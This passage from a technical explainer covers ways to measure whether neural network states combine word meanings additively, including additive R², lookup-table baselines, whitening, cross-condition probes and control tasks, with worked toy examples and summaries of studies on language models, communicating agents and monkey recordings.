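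| Vectors | Share by wall | Share by goal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' Q-matrices | 0.774 | 0.253 | 1.027 |
| Messages without feedback | 0.875 | 0.133 | 1.008 |
| Messages with feedback | 0.655 | 0.342 | 0.997 |
| Student's matrices | 0.181 | 0.673 | 0.854 |
| Messages from the student's matrices | 0.033 | 0.776 | 0.809 |

Without feedback, the messages formed separate clusters by wall position on a PCA plot. With feedback, they formed a gradient instead, and students performed better. Wieczorek and colleagues conclude that the messages came to prioritize the goal over the maze's layout. The goal's share rose, but the wall's share was still almost twice as large.

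The sums approximate the additive R², which neither the clusters nor the single shares reveal. A goal cannot be inside a wall, so 15 of the 225 pairs of positions are missing. Because of these gaps, a sum can exceed 1 and can be above or below the additive R² by up to one fourteenth of that R². The additive R² is therefore at least 93% in the first three rows and between 75% and 92% in the last two. Both sets of teacher messages were close to additive, although only one formed clusters, so a difference in additivity is unlikely to explain why feedback helped the students.

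The Q-matrices the autoencoder received were already at least 95% additive, so it did not have to create this structure. The main change with feedback was in the balance between the two factors.

The researchers' own measure of compositionality was the slope of a line relating the distances between messages to the distances between tasks. The slope was steeper with feedback, but the total variance of the messages was also 2.5 times as large, which makes the distances between them about 1.6 times as long. Unless the researchers rescaled the distances first, this would make the slope steeper even if the arrangement of the messages hadn't changed.

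## Scoring how far the states add up

The additive R² is the share of the variance that a sum of word vectors accounts for. On a complete grid, an experimenter can calculate it from averages alone. Unlike a plot, it uses every dimension of the states. It also covers both words of the command at once, which a set of clusters does not. Its value is hard to interpret, however, without a baseline.

### From averages to a score

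The calculation starts from one state per command, usually an average over recordings.

1. Subtract the average of all states from each state.
2. For each word, average the centered states of all commands that contain it. This gives the word's vector.
3. Predict each centered state by adding the vectors of its two words.
4. Compare the squared errors with the squared lengths of the centered states:

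additive R² = 1 − Σ |centered state − prediction|² / Σ |centered state|²

In the additive code, the average state is (2, 0.5). The word vectors are (−2, 0) for "push", (2, 0) for "lift", (0, −0.5) for "red" and (0, 0.5) for "blue". Adding the vectors for "lift" and "blue" to the average gives (4, 1), which is correct. The other three predictions are also correct, so the score is 1.

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) prove that on a complete grid no other choice of word vectors gives a smaller squared error. They call these vectors "ideal words" because they generally differ from the vectors a model produces for the words alone. They studied the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. In "green house", the noun influences the meaning of "green" in CLIP's encoding. The additive fit removes this interaction because the ideal word for "green"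 is averaged over several objects. When the researchers gave an image generator the sum of the ideal words, "green" meant only the color.

Whether that loss matters depends on the task. Trager and colleagues used CLIP to label images with attribute-object pairs. On one dataset, they replaced the vectors for 28,175 pairs with 360 ideal words, and accuracy rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On another dataset, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

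The averages give the best fit only if the grid is complete and balanced. If commands are missing, the experimenter has to solve for all word vectors together by least squares. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) did this in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* for 3,243 images, each labeled with one of 80 adjectives and one of 80 nouns. Many of the 6,400 possible pairs had no image.

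### What a lookup table scores

Suppose an agent stores every combination of *a* verbs and *b* colors separately, with each state one unit long on an axis of its own. Its additive R² follows from the size of the grid:

1. The average of all states has the entry 1/ab on every axis, so its squared length is 1/ab. The squared lengths of the centered states therefore sum to ab × (1 − 1/ab) = ab − 1.
2. Each verb occurs in b commands. The average of their states has a squared length of 1/b, and centering reduces this to 1/b − 1/ab = (a − 1)/ab. Each of the ab predictions contains one verb vector, so the verbs contribute a − 1 in total.
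3. By the same argument, the colors contribute b − 1.
4. The verb vectors are at right angles to the color vectors, so the two contributions add up:

additive R² of a lookup table = ((a − 1) + (b − 1)) / (ab − 1)

This gives 2/3 = 0.67 for two verbs and two colors, 4/8 = 0.50 for a 3 × 3 grid and 11/39 = 0.28 for a 5 × 8 grid. Small grids therefore make the agent's states look more additive than they are. In the robot-arm study, the four grids would have baselines of 0.28, 0.31, 0.43 and 0.50, so the same additive R² would be the strongest evidence of additive structure in the largest grid.

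The formula also gives the average score of any code when the experimenter shuffles the labels between whole commands. In the swapped code, for example, the three possible ways of dividing the four commands into two pairs account for 16/17, 0 and 1/17 of the variance. Assigning two of these divisions to "verb" and "color" gives an additive R² of 16/17, 1 or 1/17, which average 2/3.

Random noise in the recordings also behaves like a lookup table. If noise makes up a tenth of the variance between the average states of an otherwise additive 5 × 8 code, the expected score is about 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.93. A score slightly below 1 may therefore result from too few recordings. To tell noise from real interactions, the experimenter can split the recordings of each command in half and check whether the same interactions appear in both halves.

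### When one direction dominates

With the correct labels, the swapped code scores 16/17, or 0.94, although its color words don't compose with its verbs at all. The states for "push red" and "lift red" average to (2, 0.5), which is the overall average, so the vector for "red" is zero, and so is the vector for "blue". The prediction is (0, 0.5) for both "push" commands and (4, 0.5) for both "lift" commands. The score is still high because each prediction misses by only 0.5, while the verbs are 4 apart.

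Correcting for the baseline does not help much. On a scale where a lookup table scores 0 and a perfect fit scores 1, the swapped code still scores (0.94 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.82.

One remedy is whitening, which rescales the states so that they vary equally along every principal component. In the swapped code, the first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing each number by its standard deviation gives both a variance of 1. The verb vectors still predict the first number perfectly and nothing predicts the second, so the additive R² drops to 0.50. In general, the whitened score is the average of the scores for the individual components, so an exactly additive code keeps its score of 1.

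Uselis and colleagues whiten for this reason. In one of their constructed examples, noise unrelated to either factor affects the states, but the first factor varies so much that the additive R² is 0.813. Whitening lowers it to 0.509. In another, the states contain no information about the second factor, but the R² is 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after.

But whitening can hide an additive code. Forty average states can vary in at most 39 directions, and in a space of several hundred dimensions, a little noise will usually make them vary in all 39. Whitening then makes the 40 states equidistant, like those of a lookup table, so the score is 11/39 = 0.28 for any code. Uselis and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only the directions that simple classifiers use to read the factors and, in their main experiments, by whitening tens of thousands of individual states instead of a few averages.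 Before whitening only 40 averages, an experimenter should discard the components that are no larger than the noise.

### A score for each factor

A more direct solution is to score the verb and the color separately. The variance between states has three parts: one that depends only on the verb, one that depends only on the color, and the interaction. A suitable score for color is

color score = color variance / (color variance + interaction variance)

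The color score is the share of the color-related variance that is the same for every verb. Likewise, the verb score is the share of the verb-related variance that is the same for every color. A lookup table has a color score of 1 divided by the number of verbs and a verb score of 1 divided by the number of colors. For eight verbs and five colors, these baselines are 0.13 and 0.20.

The table includes the untrained network with one random layer from the section on baselines.

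| Score | Additive code | Swapped code | One-hot code | One random layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive R² | 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| After whitening | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Verb score | 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Color score | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The swapped code and the random layer have almost the same additive R², but their color scores are 0 and 0.87. Whitening makes the random layer look like a lookup table because its four states vary in all three possible directions. The factor scores avoid this problem because they compare variances without rescaling them. They can still hide a failure in a minor direction if the same factor has a large additive effect in other directions. If color barely affects the states, its score is a ratio of two small numbers and will vary a lot with noise, so the experimenter should report the variances as well.

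### Predicting a state that the fit has not used

All of these scores use each state to help fit the word vectors that then predict it. A stricter test leaves one command out when fitting the vectors, then uses them to predict that command's state. As in the first section, the prediction for "lift blue" is lift-red + push-blue − push-red. The experimenter can then check which command's actual state is nearest to the prediction.

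In the additive code, the prediction is exact. In the swapped code, it is (4, 2), which is 2 away from "lift blue" but only 1 away from "lift red". In the one-hot code, it is (−1, 1, 1, 0), which is also 2 away from "lift blue" but only √2 ≈ 1.41 away from "push blue" and "lift red". So in both non-additive codes, the state nearest to the prediction belongs to a wrong command.

The comparison has to include the three commands used to make the prediction. If the experimenter excluded them, "lift blue" would be the only candidate left, and every code would pass.

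The errors also give a left-out R². The experimenter leaves out each command in turn, adds up the squared errors, divides the sum by the same total variance as before and subtracts the result from 1. The left-out R² is 1 for the additive code, 0.06 for the swapped code and −4.33 for the one-hot code. A negative value means the predictions are worse than guessing the average of all states every time.

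On a complete a × b grid, this score contains no information beyond the ordinary additive R², because leaving out a single command multiplies its error by a fixed factor of ab / ((a − 1)(b − 1)). The factor is 4 for a 2 × 2 grid and 1.43 for a 5 × 8 grid. The leave-one-out score is harder to misread, however. A lookup table for 40 commands has a leave-one-out score of −0.47, whereas its ordinary score of 0.28 might be mistaken for partial structure.

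The test is more informative when the experimenter fits the word vectors only to commands the agent trained on, then predicts the states for commands it never trained on. Each prediction shows where the new state should be if the agent extends its code. Additive states for the trained commands do not guarantee that it does, as the missing "queen" illustrated. If predictions match the states for untrained commands as well as they match those for trained commands left out of the fit in the same way, the code extends to new combinations. The raw input and an untrained network need the same test.

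### Parallel shifts and right angles

Trager and colleagues show that a code is additive exactly when the difference between two states does not depend on the words their commands share. In an additive code, the change from red to blue is therefore the same for every verb. Parallelism tests check part of this condition, which is whether the changes point in the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two changes, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

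Orthogonality is a different property, which requires the directions that separate verbs to be at right angles to those that separate colors. The table gives both measures for the three codes and for the tilted additive code from the section on projections, in which "lift" adds (2, 1) and "blue" adds (1, 2).

| Code | Verb shifts, red and blue | Color shifts, push and lift | Verb and color directions |
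|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tilted additive | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Swapped | 0.88 | −1 | undefined |
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Parallelism clearly distinguishes the three kinds of code if the experimenter measures it for both factors. In the swapped code, the verb shifts are nearly parallel, but the color shifts are opposite. Measuring both factors also helps because the cosine ignores length. If "blue" added 3 to the second number under "lift" but only 1 under "push", the color shifts would have a cosine of 1 even though the code is not additive. The verb shifts, however, would have a cosine of 0.89. If all cosines are 1 for both factors, the code must be additive unless the verb and color shifts lie along the same line.

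The one-hot code passes the orthogonality test, so orthogonality alone is not evidence of composition. Nearly right angles are also common by chance in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 500 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. An additive code also doesn't need right angles. In the tilted code, subtracting the first number from twice the second gives 0 for both red commands and 3 for both blue ones, so a later layer can read the color exactly.

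Orthogonality does make reading easier. If a later layer measured color along the direction of the color shift, (1, 2), it would get 0 for "push red", 4 for "lift red", 5 for "push blue" and 9 for "lift blue". Red and blue would differ by 5 when the verb is the same, but "lift red" and "push blue" would differ by only 1, because changing the verb also moves the state along this direction. Uselis and colleagues argue that models which generalize reliably need both additivity and orthogonality, a claim that a later section examines.

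They also report a "within-concept direction similarity", which is easy to confuse with parallelism. It compares the vectors for different values of one factor, such as red and blue, after averaging over everything else. With only two colors, the centered vectors are exact opposites. Because the measure ignores the sign of the cosine, it is 1 whenever these vectors are nonzero. It cannot show whether the color shift is the same for every verb.

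Geometric regularity may also come from the input. *COAT* (Xie, Morcos and colleagues, 2022) tests whether representations of scenes with several objects have certain geometric properties beyond those in the raw pixels. In tests on simple rendered scenes, generative models designed to separate factors were less compositional than one might expect.

### Letting the parts combine in other ways

All of the scores so far penalize codes that combine words by a rule other than addition. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, leaves the choice of rule to the experimenter. His measure, tree reconstruction error (TRE), needs a way of combining two vectors, written ∘ here, and a distance δ between the actual and predicted states. A search then finds the word vectors η that minimize the total distance:

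prediction for "push red" = η_push ∘ η_red

TRE = average over commands of δ(state, prediction), using the best word vectors

For longer expressions, the same rule combines parts into larger parts, following a tree such as ((green, square), (blue, triangle)). If ∘ is addition and δ is the squared distance, TRE is the variance that the additive fit does not explain. For the swapped code, this is 0.25 out of a total variance of 4.25, so the fit explains 16/17 of the variance, as before. If ∘ can include multiplication, as in the short rule for the swapped code in the first section, the error is zero.

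Andreas proves that if every command has its own description, some function ∘ always achieves zero error, though it may be only a lookup table. He therefore concludes that the experimenter has to commit to a restricted set of functions in advance. Predicting held-out commands also helps, because a lookup table has no entry for a combination that wasn't used to fit it.

Some functions that look more flexible than plain addition are no more flexible on a grid of verbs and colors. Andreas also used the rule Aη₁ + Bη₂, where A and B are matrices that can be set during the search. This rule can distinguish "put green on blue" from "put blue on green", because the same word vector passes through a different matrix in each position. But in "push red", the first word is always a verb and the second always a color, so the rule still adds one vector per verb to one vector per color.

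In one experiment, Andreas applied TRE with addition to vectors for two-word English phrases. The vectors were learned from 250 million words of news text. Phrases that people rated as more compositional tended to have lower errors, but the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest.

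Another experiment followed a network that learned to recognize visual concepts such as "digit 8 on a black background" from two examples. During training, TRE first rose and then fell. So did the mutual information between the input and the network's state, which measures how much the state reveals about the input. The two had a correlation of 0.70 across ten runs. TRE was low at the start because the states were nearly the same for all inputs, which made them easy to predict.

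The same problem appeared when Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate. A speaker network described two objects in a short string of symbols, and a listener network had to reconstruct them. Training omitted a third of the possible object pairs. Languages with lower TRE had a smaller gap between training and test reward (correlation 0.50), but they also earned less reward overall (correlation 0.57). Many of these low-TRE languages were trivial. In some, the speaker always sent the same message.

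Such a language has a TRE of zero without expressing anything, so an experimenter who uses TRE should report it relative to the spread of the states. The additive R² is undefined in this case because the total variance in its denominator is zero. Low TRE was also unnecessary for good performance in Andreas's experiment, where two languages with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same test reward (0.61 and 0.59).

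### Comparing distances instead of vectors

Topographic similarity compares pairs of commands without using word vectors. For each pair, the experimenter counts the words that differ and measures the distance between the two states. The score is the correlation between these counts and distances across all pairs. In a compositional code, commands that share a word should have closer states than commands that share none.

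In the additive code, four pairs differ by one word, at distances 1, 1, 4 and 4, and the other two differ by two words, both at a distance of 4.12. The correlation between the number of differing words and distance is only 0.53, because changing the verb moves the state four times as far as changing the color. The swapped code scores 0.47, so the measure hardly distinguishes the two codes. After whitening, the additive code scores 1 and the swapped code scores −0.50. The one-hot code has no score because all its distances are equal.

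Andreas proves that, under certain conditions on the distance measure, if no state's TRE exceeds ε, the distance between two states is at most the distance between their descriptions plus 2ε. When ε is small, similar commands therefore have similar states, but very different commands can too. For example, if a network represents arithmetic expressions by their results, very different expressions with the same result share a state.

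Elmoznino and colleagues found further problems with topographic similarity when they built artificial codes by looking up a vector for each word and joining the vectors. Topographic similarity fell as they made the sentences longer while keeping the size of the state fixed, although more of the state's content came from combining words. It was highest for a vocabulary of a single word, which can't express any distinctions. They still consider the measure a reasonable heuristic, because simple functions tend to preserve distances.

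Distances can also help answer a different question, whether two models arrange the same commands similarly. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent to imitate a program that followed commands such as "pick up the blue key". The 108 commands combined six action phrases, six colors and three objects. The agent learned its word vectors from scratch, so they reflected only this task. For each command, the researchers listed the nearest other commands in the agent's instruction encoder and in several pretrained models, then measured how much the lists overlapped.

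| Neighbors compared | Llama | DeepSeek | BERT | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Milano and Nolfi interpret the overlap of about 0.70 with Llama and DeepSeek, language models trained to predict the next word, as evidence that language and action lead to partly shared semantic structures. The smaller overlaps suggest that the agreement is coarse. If two models agreed on which 21 commands were closest to a given one but ordered them independently, the expected overlaps would be 1/21, 5/21, 10/21 and 15/21, or 0.05, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.71. The results for Llama and DeepSeek are close to these values.

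Two lookup tables that grouped commands only by action phrase could produce this pattern. Each phrase occurs in 18 commands, so each command would have 17 neighbors in its group. If each table ordered those neighbors at random, their lists of the 15 nearest would overlap by 15/17 = 0.88 on average. The study therefore provides evidence about how closely the models resemble each other, but not about composition. The training commands also included all 108 combinations, so the results do not show how the agent would represent a new one. The same data would allow a direct test of composition, because the commands form a complete grid with three factors.

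### What the complexity-based definition would require

Elmoznino and colleagues' compositionality ratio, from the first section, does not require choosing a composition function in advance. The shortest program that produces the states from strings of discrete parts has four components: the statistics of the strings, the strings themselves, the function that turns strings into states, and the corrections for its errors. The ratio is the total length of all four divided by the combined length of the last two, so it is low when the function needs many corrections.

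For example, if each state consists of ten 8-bit numbers, one vector takes 80 bits. For eight verbs and five colors, an additive code needs 12 vectors, or 960 bits, and a lookup table needs 40, or 3,200 bits. Naming one of 40 equally likely commands takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. If both codes reproduce the states perfectly and fixed overhead is negligible, 40 recordings of randomly chosen commands give ratios of 1.22 for the additive code and 1.07 for the lookup table. With 400 recordings, the ratios are 3.22 and 1.67. The additive code scores higher in both cases, but the ratios depend on the amount of data and the precision of the numbers, so they are comparable only when both are equal.

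Calculating the ratio exactly would require a search through all possible strings, string statistics and functions, which is not feasible. When the words are already known, as they are for commands, Elmoznino and colleagues use a simpler version that keeps those words fixed. They estimate its denominator by prequential coding:

1. Put the recorded states in a sequence and encode the first few without a trained model.
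2. Train a network to predict states from their commands, using only the states encoded so far.
3. Encode the next state. The better the network predicts it, the fewer bits this takes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end, and add up the bits.

If the words combine by a simple rule, the network learns it early and the total is small, but if the states are arbitrary, earlier ones do not help it predict new ones. In an experiment with communicating networks, the ratio was 1, the lowest possible value, after ordinary training. It was higher when the researchers periodically reset the networks and retrained them on the previous generation's language.

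In that experiment, the encoded objects were symbolic, so the researchers could calculate the numerator exactly. An agent's latent states are continuous, so the experimenter would have to round them to a chosen precision and estimate their complexity. When Elmoznino and colleagues compared five natural languages, they avoided estimating the numerator by assuming that all five were equally expressive. Two agents may well differ in expressiveness. For a single agent, however, one can compare the prequential code length for the true commands with the length after shuffling the labels between commands. The states are the same in both cases, so their total complexity cancels out.

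## Decoding a word in combinations the probe has not seen

The additive R² scores the whole arrangement of the states, while a probe tests only whether a simple classifier can tell from a state that the command contained "blue". A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training chooses the weights and threshold that separate the red commands from the blue ones. The agent's own layers also compute weighted sums, so a word that a linear probe can read is easily available to the next layer. An intervention is needed to determine whether the agent acts on that word.

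### Why ordinary accuracy is weak evidence

Experimenters usually train the probe on some recordings of every command and test it on other recordings of the same commands. Success on this test shows that the probe tolerates noise, but not that the states have parts. In the one-hot code, a probe with weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) decodes color perfectly, giving 1 for both blue commands and −1 for both red ones. With weights (1, −1, −1, 1), it decodes a meaningless grouping of "push red" with "lift blue" equally well. Because each command has its own weight, the probe can produce any labeling of the commands.

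In the two-dimensional swapped code, an ordinary probe fails because no straight line classifies the color correctly in more than three of the four verb-color combinations. But a small addition to the code can remove this failure. If a third unit is 0 for red and 0.2 for blue under both verbs, a probe can ignore the first two units and read the color perfectly, although most of the color's effect on the states still depends on the verb.

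### Training on one verb and testing on another

The cross-condition test withholds whole commands from the probe:

1. Choose a factor to read, such as color.
2. Train the probe on the commands with one verb, "push red" and "push blue".
3. Test it on the commands with the other verb, "lift red" and "lift blue".
4. Exchange the verbs, repeat, and average the two accuracies.

In the additive code, the push commands differ only in the second number, so the probe sets its threshold at 0.5 on that number. "Lift red" has 0 there and "lift blue" has 1, so the probe labels both correctly. In the swapped code, the same probe labels "lift red" as blue and "lift blue" as red. In the one-hot code, training gives weights (−1, 1, 0, 0). Both lift commands score exactly 0, which is also the threshold, so the answers depend on noise and half are right. Training on "lift" and testing on "push" gives the same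 results, so average accuracy is 100% for the additive code, 0% for the swapped code and 50% for the one-hot code.

The table also includes the tilted additive code, in which "lift" adds (2, 1) and "blue" adds (1, 2). The table's entries are for a probe that places its boundary as far as possible from the training states.

| Test of the color probe | Additive | Tilted additive | Swapped | One-hot |
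|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same commands as in training | 100% | 100% | 75% at best | 100% |
| Train on one verb, test on the other | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Train on three commands, test on the fourth | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

If a probe scores 0%, reversing its answers would get every color right, so the states do contain the color, but the verb reverses the color's effect on them. Averaging over verbs can hide this. If four of eight verbs reverse the color, a probe trained on one verb will be right for three of the other seven and wrong for four. The average of 43% looks like the result for a lookup table, so the experimenter should also report the score for each pair of verbs.

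Some scores below chance come from the design of the test. In the last row, holding out "lift blue" leaves two red commands and one blue one for training. The one-hot state for "lift blue" has nothing in common with the training states, so the probe predicts the more common color, which is always the wrong one. Holding out a whole verb avoids the imbalance.

The tilted code shows the opposite risk. It is exactly additive, but a probe trained only on "push" commands measures color along (1, 2), a direction that also picks up the verb. Adding a third training command helps only in some cases. With "lift red" added, the probe measures color along (−1, 2), which the verb does not affect, and decodes "lift blue" correctly. With "lift blue" added instead, the probe keeps the direction (1, 2) and misclassifies "lift red" as blue. In a larger grid, training on all verbs but one keeps the colors balanced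 and shows the probe how several verbs shift the states, although the remaining verb may shift the states in another direction.

A perfect score also does not prove that a code is additive. Suppose the second number is −0.5 for "push red", 0.5 for "push blue", −1.5 for "lift red" and 1.5 for "lift blue". The test gives 100% in both directions, although changing red to blue adds three times as much under "lift" as under "push". A high score does show that a boundary learned from some verbs also separates the colors under others. A later layer can treat "blue" the same way in every command only if the code has this property.

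### Eight conditions and 35 ways to divide them

The test's usual name, cross-condition generalization performance, comes from neuroscience. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to each image switched without warning, so the monkeys had to infer which of two contexts applied.

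Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. For each division, the researchers trained a probe on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining two, averaging over all 16 choices.

Shortly after an image appeared, an ordinary probe decoded the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but the cross-condition score was at chance. Ordinary accuracy was also about 90% in the anterior cingulate cortex, in a window that ended before the neurons could respond to the image. The cross-condition score there was about 80%, a difference between the two cases that ordinary probes would have missed.

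A random arrangement of eight conditions rarely scores exactly 50%, because some conditions line up by accident. Bernardi and colleagues therefore moved the average state for each condition to a random position, kept the total variance and much of the noise structure, and repeated the test many times. The spread of these scores shows how far a result must be from 50% to count as more than an accident. Shuffling individual recordings would be a weaker control, as the section on baselines explains.

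The researchers also tried the test on a network whose relevant factors they had chosen. The network classified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by whether they were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. Ordinary probes of the last hidden layer could read all 35 divisions of the digits into two equal groups with close to 100% accuracy. Only the two divisions the network had learned to output had cross-condition scores significantly above those of random arrangements.

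The link to the monkeys' behavior is less clear. When the monkeys made mistakes, the cross-condition score for context fell significantly, by 0.107, 0.069 and 0.065 in three brain areas. Ordinary accuracy fell by similar amounts (0.069, 0.063 and 0.053), but those estimates were about three times as uncertain, and the drops were not significant. The comparison therefore doesn't show that only the cross-condition score falls when the monkeys make mistakes.

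Repeating the test during training can show when a shared code appears. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, the researchers trained a probe to read context from trials with one pair of colors and tested it on trials with another pair. By the end of learning, the probe generalized to the second pair. Individual neurons' preferences for one context over the other were not significantly correlated across the two color pairs at first (−0.15), but were moderately correlated later (0.37).

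### New to the probe or new to the agent

The monkeys had encountered all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that generalization to conditions new to the probe is a good proxy for generalization to conditions new to the animal, but acknowledge that this may not always hold. The assumption is risky for a trained agent, as the missing "queen" illustrated.

Suppose the agent trained on "lift blue" but the experimenter left that command out of the probe's training data. A correct answer from the probe then shows how the agent organizes commands it knows. If the agent never trained on "lift blue" either, a correct answer shows that the agent's code extends to a new combination, which is the more interesting result.

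Pooling accuracy on familiar and unseen combinations can hide a complete failure on the unseen ones. If a 5 × 8 grid has 32 trained and eight held-out combinations, a probe that chooses among five colors can be always right on the trained combinations and at chance (20%) on the held-out ones, yet still have an overall accuracy of 84%. The accuracies for trained and held-out combinations should therefore be in separate columns. The probe for the agent's held-out combinations should train only on commands that the agent trained on.

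### Random labels as a control

A powerful probe can also learn the answers itself. A network with a hidden layer could read the color from the swapped code by learning that the verb reverses it. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pair each real task with one whose labels are random. Their main example is identifying each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

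| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns random labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because its states make it easier to identify individual words.

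The equivalent control for an agent gives each command one random color label, much like the stricter shuffle described earlier. In the one-hot code, even a linear probe learns these labels perfectly, so selectivity is zero. An exactly additive code for 40 commands varies in at most 11 directions, and a linear probe can fit fewer than 1% of random two-way labelings of its states without error. But with enough noise dimensions, the probe could also learn random labels for this code's average states. The control should therefore use the same recordings and settings as the real probe.

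A probe can have low selectivity without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it appear the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the random labels. The one-hot code illustrates this objection, because it gives every command its own axis and so lets a linear probe fit random labels. Whether the probe or the representation explains the accuracy, it is not evidence of a separate part for color.

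Control tasks are still used, and the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. A good control tests a specific alternative explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a language model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into the model. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Against the second control, all 50 probes at the layers of interest had positive selectivity, with averages of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models tested.

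Selectivity can show that color is easier to decode than an arbitrary grouping of the commands, but the cross-condition test is still needed to show that a boundary learned under "push" also works under "lift".

### Networks that follow written instructions

Riveland and Pouget (2024) applied the cross-condition test most extensively to networks that act on instructions, in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*. Their recurrent network learned 50 simple tasks, such as responding in the direction of the stronger of two stimuli. Many of the tasks differ in a single respect. For example, an "anti" version requires responding in the direction of the weaker stimulus, and other versions restrict the task to one of two sensory channels.

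A pretrained language model with fixed weights processed the instruction, and a trainable linear layer compressed its output to 64 numbers. The researchers trained each network on 45 tasks and tested it on the other five. Two controls received no language. SimpleNet got an unrelated vector for each task, and StructureNet got a combination of hand-designed vectors for features such as "weaker" or "first channel". SimpleNet's input is close to a lookup table, and StructureNet's is close to an additive code.

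| Network | Source of task information | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | Unrelated vectors | 39% |
| GPTNet | GPT-2 | 57% |
| BoWNet | List of the words present | 64% |
| BERTNet | BERT | 66% |
| GPTNet (XL) | Larger GPT-2 | 68% |
| CLIPNet | CLIP's text encoder | 68% |
| SBERTNet | BERT tuned to compare sentences | 79% |
| SBERTNet (L) | Larger version | 83% |
| StructureNet | Hand-designed features | 88% |

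SimpleNet's 39% comes from behavior that suits every task, such as waiting for the signal before responding. The GPT-2 networks' low scores are historical results and don't indicate how well current language models would do.

For the cross-condition test, Riveland and Pouget defined eight contrasts, such as "weakest" versus "strongest". For each contrast, they trained a linear probe on one pair of tasks that differed in that way and tested it on other such pairs, using the recurrent network's activity when the stimulus appeared. In the main analysis, they scored only tasks that the network had not trained on, so the results reflect how well the network itself generalized. StructureNet scored highest, followed by SBERTNet (L) and SBERTNet. CLIPNet and BERTNet came next, with no significant difference between them, then GPTNet (XL) and GPTNet. BoWNet scored higher than GPTNet and far higher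 than SimpleNet.

This order nearly matches the order of success. Across tasks, the correlation between the cross-condition score and success was 0.606, so the score accounts for about 37% of the variation in success. The calculation appears to pool all nine networks. If so, much of the correlation could come from differences between language models rather than between tasks within one network.

One held-out task was to respond to the weaker stimulus in the first channel. On a plot of the first three principal components, StructureNet and SBERTNet (L) had a consistent direction from "stronger" to "weaker" that extended to this task, and they succeeded in 92% and 82% of trials, respectively. GPTNet (XL) had no distinct direction of this kind and succeeded in 6%.

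Some of the structure came from the text. In the SBERT models, the cross-condition score rose gradually through the layers of the language model, which had never been trained on the tasks. In the GPT-2, BERT and CLIP models, the score stayed low until the 64-number layer, which was trained on the tasks. Giving the networks the instruction for a different held-out task sharply reduced the scores in the recurrent network, so its structure depended on what the instruction meant.

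The researchers also built task vectors by adding and subtracting others. For the task above, they took the vector for "weaker, second channel", subtracted "stronger, second channel" and added "stronger, first channel". With these vectors, SimpleNet's success on unseen tasks rose from 39% to 60%, and the networks with language models did much better. So even unrelated task vectors can be recombined to some extent if the experimenter does the arithmetic.

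### People and networks that combine three rules

*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with networks on tasks that each combined a logical rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule. There were four rules of each kind, which made 64 combinations. People practiced four combinations that together covered all 12 rules, then performed the rest inside a brain scanner. They were right in 87.67% of trials on practiced combinations and 84.17% on new ones; guessing would give 25%. On new combinations, accuracy was slightly higher when two rules matched a practiced combination (84.86%) than when only one did (83.48%).

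An additive code for these tasks has ten free vectors, so four practiced combinations could not determine it. People must have relied on what they already knew about the rules, as Ito and colleagues also point out. To give small networks some of this knowledge, the researchers first trained them on single rules. These networks reached 31.51% accuracy on the full set of 64 unseen combinations, a small but reliable gain over the 23.25% reached by networks without this training.

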